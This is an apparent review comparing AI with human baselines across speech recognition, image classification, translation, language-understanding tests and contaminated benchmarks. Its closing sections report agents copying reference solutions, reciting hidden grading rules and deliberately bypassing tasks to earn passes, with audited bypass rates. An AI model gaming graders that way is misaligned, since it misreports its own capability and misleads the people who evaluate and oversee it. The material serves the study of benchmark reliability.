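The listeners were not professional transcribers, which may be why they lost on clean speech. That explains their results on the noisy recordings less convincingly, because noise added 9.5 points to their error rate and only 2 points to Parakeet's. The wav2vec 2.0 model beat the listeners on clean speech but made twice as many errors as they did in noise, which fits its poor results outside LibriSpeech.

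Software that removes noise raised error rates for people and for the better recognisers. With the most helpful of five programs, the listeners' error rate rose from 14.4 to 18.8 per cent, and Parakeet's from 5.0 to 10.2 per cent. De Oliveira and colleagues think the recognisers had trained on plenty of noisy speech but not on the distortions these programs leave.

Whisper sometimes gets stuck repeating a phrase. The researchers capped the error rate of any one transcript at 100 per cent because of this, so the averages don't show how severe the problem can be. Without the cap, Whisper's worst transcript in a larger set of recordings had an error rate of about 2,160 per cent.

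Other people's voices are a harder kind of noise, even for the newest systems. The late-2026 test in *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) covered eleven systems, including services from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Zoom. One part used audiobook sentences played in a room where several people were talking, with the microphone far away, and error rates ranged from 38.7 to 94.9 per cent. Not all of the errors were misheard words, since Google's Gemini returned no text within 30 seconds for 67 of the 100 clips.

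### Damaged and overlapping speech

People did better than speech recognisers on emergency-radio messages corrupted by digital errors. In *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing*, Janak, Dozier and colleagues (2025) had a synthetic voice read random number plates in the "Alfa, Bravo" alphabet. They compressed the recordings as a radio or mobile phone would and added bursts of errors of different lengths. Twenty-nine crowd workers heard each message once and typed the plate. Google's recogniser and two versions of Whisper did the same task, helped by a program that matched each garbled word to the most similar word in the alphabet.

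The crowd workers were significantly more accurate than Google's system in every condition, and than Whisper in nearly all of them. Janak and colleagues conclude that Whisper was more accurate than people on short bursts of errors with one type of compression, but the difference was not statistically significant. According to a caption in the paper, those recordings had only compression and no digital errors. So Whisper matched people on messages without digital errors and was less accurate than them on damaged ones.

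One possible reason that models beat people in noise but lose to them here is that a number plate is random, so a model can't predict a missing letter from its neighbours as it can a missing word in a sentence. Models were also probably trained on far more traffic noise and chatter than corrupted radio. But the two studies used different models and listeners, which could explain some of the contrast.

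The evidence on overlapping voices is weaker. For *Moravec's Paradox*, Noever and McKee (2025) collected clips with competing speakers, heavy noise, echoes and warped speech. People solved 52 per cent and the best model, a version of GPT-4o that accepts audio, solved 6.9 per cent. But only nine volunteers took part, they heard 23 clips while the models were tested on 131, and most of the other models were small versions of Whisper. The paper's figure of 917 challenges counts each of the 131 clips once for each of seven models. The models were clearly bad at this task, but the figures don't give a reliable estimate of how far ahead people were. Using software to separate overlapping voices first improved the machine's accuracy on those clips considerably.

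### Whispering

All eleven systems in the late-2026 test handle clearly read normal speech well, and some of them lose much of it when the speaker whispers. Mansoor and colleagues used recordings of 107 people who read the same passage aloud twice, once normally and once in a whisper. These are the results for seven of the systems:

| System | Error rate, normal | Error rate, whispered | Whispered words left out |
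|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | 0.9% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 1.3% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI GPT-Live-Transcribe | 1.3% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3.6 Pro | 1.2% | 8.1% | 7.3% |
| Whisper Large v3 | 1.5% | 11.5% | 10.4% |
| Zoom Scribe | 0.9% | 25.0% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 1.1% | 32.0% | 30.6% |

Gemini and Zoom are tied in the first column, so nobody could have predicted this from those scores. In a smaller test of 16 whispered messages from one speaker, Qwen, Zoom and two AssemblyAI models left out 26 to 32 per cent of the words, while the other seven systems left out at most 3 per cent.

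Some words are lost before they reach the recogniser. Many applications first run a detector that checks whether anyone is speaking, and a whisper can fail to trigger it. The researchers ran Qwen themselves, and when they made their detector less strict, the share of words left out of the 16 messages fell from 32 to 6 per cent. Similar changes did little for Zoom and AssemblyAI, whose internal workings outsiders can't inspect.

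The lowest error rates may make the models look better than they are, because every speaker read a well-known passage that could have been in the training data. It is also unclear how many of the whispered words a human listener would have missed.

### Speech impairments and children

A recogniser trained for one person can transcribe isolated phrases better than most people who know that person well. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (Nadrchal, Swain and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for a Czech teenager with severe dysarthria (poor control of the muscles used in speech) and a permanent opening in the windpipe. An ordinary version of Whisper got no words right. The researchers trained a small version on standard Czech, then on speech altered to resemble the teenager's, and finally on about 27 hours of the teenager's own speech.

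They compared it with people on 25 recordings of one to three words, counting wrong characters instead of wrong words:

| | Character error rate |
|---|---|
| Eight strangers, average | 118% |
| Four of the teenager's assistants, average | 71% |
| Personalised recogniser | 57% |
| Best assistant | 42% |

The best assistant was also one of the researchers and had prepared the dataset, which gave them a good idea of what the teenager might be saying. The recogniser had a similar advantage because it had been trained on conversations written in the same way. The test didn't let the assistants watch the speaker's face or ask again, as they can in daily life, so the result doesn't mean that the recogniser would do better than the assistants in a real conversation.

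General-purpose systems do worse on impaired speech than on ordinary speech. *Task-Dependent Linguistic Measures in Aphasia Discourse* (2026) cites a 2025 test of four systems on speech from people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The best had a median word error rate of about 21 per cent, and all four captured too few verbs.

Results for children depend heavily on the recordings. In *Transcribing Children's Speech* (Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the best model tested had an error rate of 5.54 per cent on one collection of Dutch children's speech and 70.37 per cent on another. The first collection is quiet, and the model had trained on other recordings from it. The second was new to the model, is noisier, and contains mostly single words from children still learning to read. Because these differences occur together, the comparison can't show which mattered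 most.

People had some trouble with the second collection too. Two annotators judged whether each child had read the prompt correctly, and they disagreed about 8.5 per cent of the recordings. This suggests that the recordings were much easier for people than for the machine, although the figure isn't a word error rate.

### Race, dialect and accent

In 2020, researchers found that recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft had an average error rate of 35 per cent on Black Americans' speech and 19 per cent on white Americans' speech, according to *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025).

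Scott and colleagues found a smaller gap in a test of four commercial systems, with error rates of 20 per cent for Black speakers and 15 per cent for white speakers. All the speakers read words in the sentence "write ___ today", so differences in grammar or vocabulary can't explain the gap. Differences in pronunciation might, because some speakers pronounce "pen" like "pin", for example, and a system may then write the wrong word. The study was published in 2025 but tested the systems as they were in 2022, and it had only four speakers from each group. Scott and colleagues describe the gaps as consistent across systems, but IBM's system had an error rate of 21 per cent for both groups.

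More recent models have not closed the gap. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, ran nine open models on about 26,000 recordings of people in the United States reading the same set of prompts. Of the seven ethnic groups, Black speakers had the highest error rate with every model. Two of the models show why the size of the gap is a poor guide on its own:

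| | Black speakers | White speakers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 8.45% | 2.79% | 3.0 |
| Whisper Large v3 | 10.25% | 9.42% | 1.1 |

Whisper is much fairer than Qwen when measured by the ratio of error rates between groups, but a Black user would still get a better transcript from Qwen. Ginjala and colleagues recommend reporting both each group's error rate and the ratio.

These studies compare machines' error rates across groups of speakers, but they don't compare machines with people. Some groups' recordings may simply have been harder to hear, for instance because of cheaper microphones. Human error rates, which Stolcke and Droppo used to check for an effect of familiar voices, would help show whether this was the case.

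A claim about learners of English also lacks a comparison with human listeners on the same recordings. McGuire (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English*, tested five systems on English spoken by native speakers of six other languages. The lowest error rates were 5.4 per cent on read sentences and 6.3 per cent on stories told freely, using a measure slightly more lenient than word error rate. McGuire describes the result for read speech as approaching human accuracy, but the human figures came from other recordings, including LibriSpeech and Switchboard. People might do worse on accented speech.

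Accents also affect assistants that answer spoken questions. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 answered 93.8 per cent of questions correctly for speakers with a General American accent and 88.1 per cent for those with a Mandarin accent. It therefore failed almost twice as often with the Mandarin-accented speakers (11.9 against 6.2 per cent).

Outside standard English the differences can be much larger. All eleven systems that Mansoor and colleagues tested had error rates of 49 to 62 per cent on Emirati Arabic, though the dialect has no standard spelling, so some of those errors may be valid alternative spellings. *ASR Under the Stethoscope* (Kumar, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2025) tested eight systems on psychiatric interviews in India. Some that did well on Indian English failed when speakers mixed languages, and accuracy differed between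 patients and clinicians.

### Errors that matter more than others

Two transcripts with the same word error rate can do very different amounts of harm. Suppose that a nurse dictates "do not give Anna fifty milligrams until the doctor calls". Each of these invented transcripts has one error in ten words:

| Transcript | Error rate | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| do not give Anna fifty milligrams until doctor calls | 10% | none |
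| do give Anna fifty milligrams until the doctor calls | 10% | reverses the instruction |
| do not give Hannah fifty milligrams until the doctor calls | 10% | names the wrong patient |
| do not give Anna fifteen milligrams until the doctor calls | 10% | changes the dose |

Names barely affect the score because they are rare. In Mansoor and colleagues' English dictations, Deepgram's Nova-3 got 81.4 per cent of words in names right, compared with 91.1 per cent of other words. Only 183 of the 10,776 words belonged to names, so the difference added just

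0.097 × 183 / 10,776 ≈ 0.2 points

to its error rate. Harmless differences in how systems write numbers can have a bigger effect. In the same test, Qwen wrote 68 per cent of the numbers that should have been digits as words, such as "seven" for "7", and each one counted as an error.

Invented text is more worrying, because it can look like a normal transcript. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (Sayed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes hallucinations as fluent text unrelated to the speech. *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?* (2025), a study of older Dutch speakers, distinguishes hallucinations from mishearings and from loops such as "Welcome to Amsterdam to Amsterdam to Amsterdam".

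Ginjala and colleagues found that two versions of Whisper had similar error rates on Indian-accented English but made different kinds of mistakes:

| | Total error rate | Wrong words | Added words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 17.6% | 12.9% | 3.2% |
| Whisper Large v3 | 19.0% | 8.3% | 9.6% |

The larger model replaced fewer words with wrong ones but added three times as many. About 43 per cent of its additions came from repetition loops, which a reader would notice. Another 9 per cent were invented content that changed the meaning. For example, it transcribed "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" as "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". Its rate of added words was about 1 per cent on American accents, so the risk fell mainly on speakers with Indian accents. The study's five newer models, which contain a large language model, all had rates below 3.1 per cent on the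 Indian-accented recordings, and most of their additions were harmless words such as "the".

Missing text can be just as hard to notice. Universal-3.6 Pro cut off the last three or more words of 4 of the 16 whispered messages, and nothing in the transcript showed that words were missing. Some systems also drop whole sentences in another language. With only English selected, Gemini, Deepgram and Whisper lost the other language in 86 to 99 per cent of recordings that combined it with English. That suits some users, but a bilingual speaker could lose half a message.

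### Results by condition

The table gives word error rates unless otherwise noted. A dash means the study had no comparable human result, and the dates are publication dates.

| Condition | People | Machine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcasts, calls and meetings | slightly more accurate | Whisper slightly less accurate | 2022 |
| Religious radio | 2.57% (disagreement between two people) | 5.14% (Whisper large-v3-turbo) | 2026 |
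| Clean read sentences | 4.9% | 1.9% (Whisper large-v3-turbo) | 2026 |
| Noisy read sentences | 14.4% | 5.0% (Parakeet v2) | 2026 |
| Number plates over damaged radio | more accurate | Google and Whisper less accurate | 2025 |
| Overlapping and distorted speech | 52% of 23 clips solved | 6.9% of 131 clips solved (GPT-4o audio) | 2025 |
| Whispered passage, 107 speakers | – | 1.1% to 32.0% (eleven systems) | 2026 |
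| One speaker with severe dysarthria | 71% of characters wrong (assistants' average) | 57% of characters wrong (personalised Whisper) | 2026 |
| Dutch children, quiet and noisy collections | – | 5.5% and 70.4% (Whisper, retrained) | 2026 |
| Non-native English, read | – | 5.4% (Whisper, more lenient measure) | 2025 |
| Black and white Americans, same set of prompts | – | 8.5% and 2.8% (Qwen3-ASR 1.7B) | 2026 |

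## Did other claims of human-level performance hold up?

Researchers reported human-level results in image classification in 2015 and in Chinese–English translation in 2018. Over roughly the same period, systems passed the human scores on popular tests of language understanding. As with speech, these comparisons depend heavily on who the people were and how the researchers tested them.

### Image classification

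The ImageNet contest asked systems to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, including more than a hundred breeds of dog. A system made five guesses per photograph and was scored correct if any of them matched the label. In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported an error rate of 4.94 per cent, the first below the published human rate of 5.1 per cent.

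That human rate came from one person. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account of the contest, this annotator practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500 from the test, at about one a minute. A second annotator, who had practised on only 100, did much worse. The table also gives the error rate of GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, on the same photographs, as a guide to how hard each sample was:

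| | Photographs | Error rate | GoogLeNet on the same photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second annotator | 258 | 12.0% | 5.8% |
| First annotator | 1,500 | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| He and colleagues' system | 100,000 | 4.94% | 6.7% |
| Both annotators wrong | 204 | 2.4% | 4.9% |

The machine's lead over the first annotator comes to

(0.051 − 0.0494) × 1,500 ≈ 2 photographs

With a sample of 1,500, that person's true error rate could have been between about 4.0 and 6.2 per cent, so the result was a tie with one annotator. The last row suggests that two people working together could have done better than either alone, if they could work out which of them was right.

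He and colleagues wrote that their result did not mean machine vision was better than human vision in general, and that machines still made obvious mistakes with everyday objects.

The claim soon became secure by the contest's own measure. A ResNet won in 2015 with an error rate of 3.57 per cent, too far below the human score of 5.1 per cent for chance to be a likely explanation. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still gives about 5 per cent as the error rate of "a trained human", so one person's score has stood for human ability for more than a decade.

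But the contest's scoring didn't show some of what people do well. ImageNet has five classes of turtle, so a system that recognises a turtle can guess all five and be right without telling them apart. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) allowed only one guess but accepted any label that correctly described something in the photograph. To find those labels, three of the researchers reviewed 182,597 different predictions that 72 models made on about 40,000 photographs.

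Five of the researchers then trained for two months and labelled 2,000 photographs. Half came from the original ImageNet and half from the later replication, on which models had done worse. These are the accuracies of the best model and of the labellers with the highest and lowest overall scores:

| | ImageNet | New photographs | ImageNet, objects only | New photographs, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
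| Best model | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| Best labeller | 97.3% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 97.0% |
| Weakest labeller | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |

All five labellers were 3 to 9 points more accurate than the models of early 2015. The 2015 headline was therefore wrong when it appeared, if read as a claim about how accurately trained people can do this task. On the new photographs, every labeller's accuracy stayed within a point of their accuracy on the original ones, while the models lost 5 to 8 points.

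These labellers were unusually well prepared. They had written a guide to 431 of the classes and could look at 100 example photographs of any class while they worked. Three of them, not including the best labeller, had also seen the test photographs during the earlier review, though they then stayed away from the data for six months.

Models overtook this stronger baseline two years later. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, formed a panel of five to examine every apparent mistake by two large models. One model had made 676. The panel decided that in 298 of these cases the model's answer was right or arguable, or the label was at fault. (The title refers to a model that answered "bagel" for an unbaked bagel labelled "dough".) They then compared the models with Shankar and colleagues' best labeller on the same 1,000 photographs:

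| | All classes | Living things | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better model | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| Best labeller | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |

The model made about 14 mistakes and the labeller about 26. The comparison may have favoured the models a little, because the panel reviewed only the models' mistakes afresh and rescored the labeller's old answers. This matters because the review raised one model's accuracy on the larger test set from 96.3 to 97.9 per cent, which is more than the final gap between model and labeller. However, Shankar and colleagues had already reviewed the labellers' answers once.

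The sample had one photograph per class, 410 of living things and 590 of objects. The model's lead on living things was therefore about 12 photographs, and the labeller's lead on objects was about one. Nearly all of the model's advantage came from telling species and breeds apart.

This narrower claim has held up from the start. In the organisers' 2014 comparison, the first annotator made 28 mistakes of this kind and GoogLeNet made 7, even though GoogLeNet made more mistakes overall. He et al. gave the same explanation for their result. None of the studies tested zoologists, so they show only that machines are better at it than well-trained amateurs.

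The panel judged that 36 to 41 per cent of the models' remaining mistakes would look obviously wrong to a person who understood the classes.

### ImageNet's labels in 2026

The organisers estimated in 2014 that about 0.3 per cent of the labels were wrong. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled the 50,000 photographs that researchers normally use for testing and put the figure at about 12 per cent (*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, 2026). In 8.3 per cent of the photographs, the original label matched none of the new labels, and another 3.8 per cent showed nothing from the 1,000 classes. Careless labelling explains only part of the difference between the two estimates, because they use different photographs and Volkov and colleagues revised the definitions of some classes.

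Relabelling affected some models much more than others. The table covers photographs with a single correct label, and compares GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, with EVA-02, which had trained on ImageNet's own labels:

| | Old label right | Old label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80.9% | 46.1% |
| EVA-02 | 96.9% | 35.6% |

EVA-02 was far more accurate where the old label was right, but less accurate where the label was wrong. This resembles the way the speech recognisers reproduced mistakes in their reference transcripts. A model trained on ImageNet's labels may have learned its labellers' habits. Another possible explanation is that suggestions from general-purpose models influenced the annotators, who could see them while checking their work. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

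A test derived from another can have a higher rate of labelling errors than the original. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36 per cent of the images in ImageNet-Hard have a wrong label, though for part of the set this depends on one volunteer's judgement. A test made up of images that models get wrong also tends to collect images with wrong labels.

Volkov and colleagues tested only models on the new labels, so there is no human score to compare with theirs. The best evidence on how people perform is still the 2022 comparison, in which models did better than people overall and about as well on objects.

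### Chinese–English translation

Translation is harder to score than classification because a sentence can have many good translations. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues at Microsoft (2018) therefore asked bilingual crowd workers to judge the results. The workers saw a Chinese sentence with one English translation and used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately it conveyed the meaning. The team defined human parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of machine and human translations.

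These are the average scores on news from a 2017 translation competition:

| Translation | Score |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's best research system | 69.0 |
| Professional translators, working from scratch | 68.5 |
| People correcting Google Translate's output | 67.3 |
| Sogou, the competition's best system | 62.3 |
| The competition's own human translation | 62.1 |
| Microsoft's public service, October 2017 | 56.0 |
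| Google's public service, October 2017 | 54.1 |

Hassan and colleagues deserve credit for choosing a demanding human baseline. The competition's own human translation contained known errors, and Sogou's score did not differ significantly from its score. If the researchers had used that translation as the baseline, Sogou would already have reached parity under the same definition. They also stated that their result might not apply to other languages or kinds of text.

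However, the result came from a research system that combined the output of nine models. The service Microsoft offered the public scored 13 points lower.

The definition also makes parity easier to reach when judges are careless, because noisier judgements make a significant difference harder to find. Hassan and colleagues ran the same evaluation three times. In the second run, the judges could not reliably separate the corrected Google translations from those professionals had made from scratch. When the team pooled all three runs, the difference was significant.

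Hassan and colleagues planted damaged translations to catch judges who weren't paying attention. This check would remove careless judges, but not careful ones who miss mistakes that a professional translator would notice.

The most serious objection concerns context. Chinese sentences often omit the subject, so the translator has to supply one. Suppose a news story introduces a female minister, and a later sentence reads only "resigned on Friday". A system that translates each sentence separately might write "He resigned on Friday". A judge who sees only that sentence has no reason to mark it down, but anyone reading the whole story would notice the mistake.

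Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, tested whether raters judge translations differently when they see whole documents instead of single sentences. The raters compared a human and a machine translation of the same text for accuracy and fluency. They preferred the human translation more strongly when judging whole documents. Läubli and colleagues concluded that machine translation had become good enough that the decisive errors were hard or impossible to see in a single sentence.

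Later reassessments also used professional translators as judges and looked separately at texts originally written in Chinese. The original language matters because a Chinese article translated from English may keep English phrasing and sentence structure, which would make it easier to translate back.

*Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), one of these reassessments, complains of "hyperbolic claims from large MT developers". That description fits some announcements, such as the translation company SDL's claim that year to have "cracked" translation from Russian into English. It is less fair to Hassan and colleagues' paper, which stated its definition and limits clearly. Their result supports parity on separate sentences judged by bilingual crowd workers. Their claim was wrong even at the time if it meant that the system could translate a news article as well as a professional.

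*Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) addressed claims from the 2019 competition, which involved newer systems. The 2018 experiment can't show whether the language models of 2026 match professional translators, because it tested much older systems and its raters did not judge whole articles.

### Language understanding

SQuAD and SuperGLUE were two of the best-known tests of language understanding before general-purpose chatbots. In SQuAD, a system reads a paragraph from Wikipedia and marks the words that answer a question. SuperGLUE combines ten tasks, such as answering yes/no questions about a passage. By 2023, the best systems outscored people by 8.3 points on the first version of SQuAD and by 4.1 points on the second. On SuperGLUE, they outscored people on six of the ten tasks, and people ranked eighth overall.

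Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined how the creators of these tests had measured human performance. For the first version of SQuAD, its creators collected answers to each question from at least three people, treated one answer as the human attempt and scored it against the others. They advised workers to answer five questions in two minutes, or 24 seconds per question.

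This method counts disagreement as error. If one person marks "1945" and the others mark "in 1945", the first answer fails an exact-match test even though everyone understood the paragraph. A system trained on thousands of such answers can learn how much of a phrase people usually mark. Declerck and colleagues think the method probably underestimated human performance. The second version used a majority vote over about five answers, and the machines' lead was half as large.

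SuperGLUE's human scores came from several different procedures:

| Task | How researchers measured people | People | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 100 items, majority of five workers | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| Questions about several sentences (MultiRC) | 166 items, majority of four native speakers | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| Reading with common sense (ReCoRD) | 2,257 workers, paid about $3.60 an hour | 91.7 | 96.4 |
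| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | 500 items, majority of five workers | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| Does a word have the same sense twice? (WiC) | 300 items, average of individual scores | 80.0 | 77.7 |

On most tasks, people answered only a small sample of the questions while systems answered them all. For BoolQ the sample was about 3 per cent of the test. The standard error of a score of 89 per cent on 100 questions is

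√(0.89 × 0.11 / 100) ≈ 3.1 points

so the workers' true score could have been anywhere from about 83 to 95 per cent. The best system's score of 92.4 is well inside that range, and its lead is therefore no evidence that it was better than the workers.

The machines' lead on MultiRC was larger, but the answer key had faults. For a question about what affects a moving object's change in motion, the key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. A careful reader would accept both answers and lose a point. Declerck and colleagues point out that a system may still give the expected answer in such cases by exploiting accidental patterns that training and test data share.

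Some of the human scores came from a majority vote among five people, which is usually more accurate than one typical person, so this choice may have favoured people over the machines. People still outscored the machines on WiC, where the researchers averaged individual scores instead.

Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence for superhuman performance, but that without a properly designed comparison, nobody could claim people were still better either. They are right about most of the scores, since the claims were unsupported when people made them but not necessarily false.

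ChatGPT's results gave a stronger reason to doubt that the leading systems understood language as people do. Those systems had trained on examples of each task. ChatGPT, which in early 2023 answered without such training, did much worse on several of them. On COPA, a test of choosing the more likely cause or effect of an event, it scored 58.0, compared with 99.4 for the best specialised system and 100 for people. Part of the gap could come from how the researchers phrased the questions, but the high scores evidently depended a good deal on preparation for these particular tests.

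Language models have improved greatly since then. In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight models on newly written inference items that resemble RTE, one of SuperGLUE's tasks, and the models did well. The result shows that the ability is now real, but not whether it exceeds people's, because there was no human score for comparison.

### How the cases compare with speech

| Claim | Human baseline | How it fared |
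|---|---|---|
| ImageNet overall, 2015 | One person, 1,500 photographs | Wrong for well-trained people, true by 2022 |
| ImageNet, species and breeds | Trained amateurs | Held up from 2014 to 2022 |
| Chinese–English news, 2018 | Professional translations, judged by sentence | Supported for separate sentences, wrong for whole articles |
| SQuAD and SuperGLUE, by 2023 | Mostly crowd workers, often on small samples | Unproven when made |

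Microsoft's speech claim and the ImageNet claim were both based on machines matching people who had limited preparation. The machines fell behind when IBM recruited better-prepared transcribers and Shankar and colleagues recruited better-prepared labellers. In both fields, machines later matched the stronger human baseline on the original test, but still lost more accuracy than people did on some newer material.

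Missing context affected both the speech and translation evaluations. Microsoft's transcribers heard each utterance in isolation, which made their task harder, so restoring the context could improve the human score. In the translation study, the judges lacked context, which made the machine's mistakes harder to see. Restoring it could expose errors that the first evaluation missed.

Speech recognition also had a more meaningful human baseline than image classification, because transcribing calls is a paid job. Hardly anyone is paid to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, and the ImageNet annotators had to learn an unfamiliar list of classes before they could compete with the models.

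Correcting the answer key helped all the recognisers by similar amounts on Switchboard, but on ImageNet it raised the scores of general-purpose models by 5 to 6 points and those of models trained on the original labels by at most 1.2. The old ImageNet labels had therefore exaggerated the gap between the two kinds of model.

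## How far do current benchmarks overstate what language models and agents can do?

The measured overstatement ranges from about a point to the entire score, depending on the benchmark and the model. The pneumonia detector's shortcut came from a pattern in its training scans. For a language model trained on much of the web, the training data may have included the test and its answers. An agent, a model that can run programs, open files and sometimes search the web, may also find the answers during the test.

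*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes at least five kinds of contamination and concludes that keeping the test set private addresses only one of them. Another kind arises while the test is being run, so a benchmark's creators cannot rule it out when they release the test.

### Test questions in the training data

*Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a search of large text collections for questions from common tests. One public collection for training language models contained 27.7 per cent of the items in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and 32.6 per cent of those in ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. A model trained on the collection would not necessarily memorise the items. In the LibriSpeech experiment, a language model trained on the test's source books gained no clear advantage from them.

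*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) offers stronger evidence. The researchers gave four base models (language models not yet trained as assistants) some solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test, along with the official answers, none of which were in the prompt. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96.3 per cent of HumanEval, which consists of short programming problems, and 80.1 per cent of GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems. DeepSeek's model reproduced 9.1 per cent of HumanEval and 0.8 per cent of GSM8K.

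The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every reproduced item wrong:

| Base model | Original average | Reproduced items marked wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 | −16.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 | −5.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 | −1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 | −1.5 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last. But the new averages understate what models can do on the items they cover, because a model might have solved many of them without having seen them. ERNIE's HumanEval score falls from 100 to 3.7 per cent, though it could surely write more of those short programs. The method also misses items that a model has learned but doesn't reproduce exactly. HumanEval+ reuses HumanEval's problems with revised reference solutions, and by this strict count ERNIE reproduced only 6.1 per cent of it.

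### Newly altered tasks

Changing the test items shows more directly how much of a score depends on familiarity. DeepSWE is a set of 113 programming tasks that, according to Epoch AI, its creators wrote from scratch to limit contamination. Lo and Lo (2026) took 89 of these tasks and changed the requirements or the starting code, updating the reference solutions and tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated their comparison with two models:

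| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | −13.3 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | −15.8 points |

Scores may have fallen because the models had seen the original tasks in training or been trained on similar ones. The altered tasks may also be harder, and there are no human scores to show whether they are. Even if familiarity explains the whole fall, each model kept about four fifths of its original score.

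Some agents also seem to know grading rules that nobody gave them. One task in Terminal-Bench, a test of work on a computer's command line, is to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach. The instructions don't mention vocal ranges, but when the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the hidden test checks. Textbooks give standard ranges for choirs, so the model may have guessed them. But while solving tasks normally, it stated apparent hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the older Kimi K3. Schaeffer and Räuker (2026) had also found that Kimi K3.1 kept following a hidden rule after they edited the task to contradict it. This resembles the speech recognisers that reproduced mistakes in the reference transcripts.

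### Answers within reach during the test

SWE-Bench Pro asks agents to make changes to real open-source software. The projects are public, so the official solution to a task may be online. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, report that one leading model copied the reference solution word for word in 351 of the tasks it passed. Once they had blocked access to the site, only 237 of those passes held up. The other 114 are worth

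114 / 731 ≈ 16 points

on the full test of 731 tasks. That is a large overstatement, but the model could solve two thirds of the tasks it had copied without copying. Like the language models that could exploit clues in MultiNLI but did not need them, it sometimes took an easy route to an answer it could have reached properly.

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, measured how often agents earn passes in ways that bypass the task. They examined 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. The table shows the share of passed SWE-Bench Pro tasks on which they found deliberate bypassing in at least one run. Within each company, the first two figures cover the same tasks:

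| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24% (Opus 4.7) | 73% (Fable 5) | 11% (Fable 5.1) |
| OpenAI | 2% (GPT-5.1) | 68% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0% (GPT-6 Astra) |

The rates rose steeply and then fell. They reflect more than the models' tendencies, because the agents ran in different software and did not all have the same access to outside information. They also don't measure how far the scores were inflated, since an agent might have passed some of the tasks without a bypass, though it probably couldn't have passed others. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5's passes had involved a bypass on 12 of those 13.

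### Five measured gaps

In July 2026, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, published an audit of 2,385 recorded runs from 15 agent benchmarks. A language model examined the record of each run, and the researchers counted a score as misleading only if the evidence established three things:

1. The test gave the agent access to information or control that it was not meant to have.
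2. The agent's result depended on that opening, or the grader itself was at fault.
3. The grader gave credit for the result.

An agent that opened a hidden file but did not use it would therefore not count. On 53 human-labelled runs, the method found 29 of the 38 cases where the agent had copied from a source and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 genuine solutions, so its counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

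Misleading scores were concentrated in a few benchmarks. They made up 67.0 per cent of 494 successful runs on Frontier Science, a set of research questions, and 24 of 36 runs on AutoLab. No other set of runs exceeded 21.7 per cent, even though the researchers had picked some of these sets because they looked suspicious. Five sets had no misleading scores.

To measure inflation, Shao and colleagues compared the score an agent received through the opening with a score for the same task without it:

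G = score with the opening − score without it

Scores run from 0 to 1, so a gap of 1.00 means that the entire score was unearned. The researchers had a suitable comparison in five cases:

| Case | What was wrong with the test | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| WildClawBench | the grader accepted an empty submission | 1.00 |
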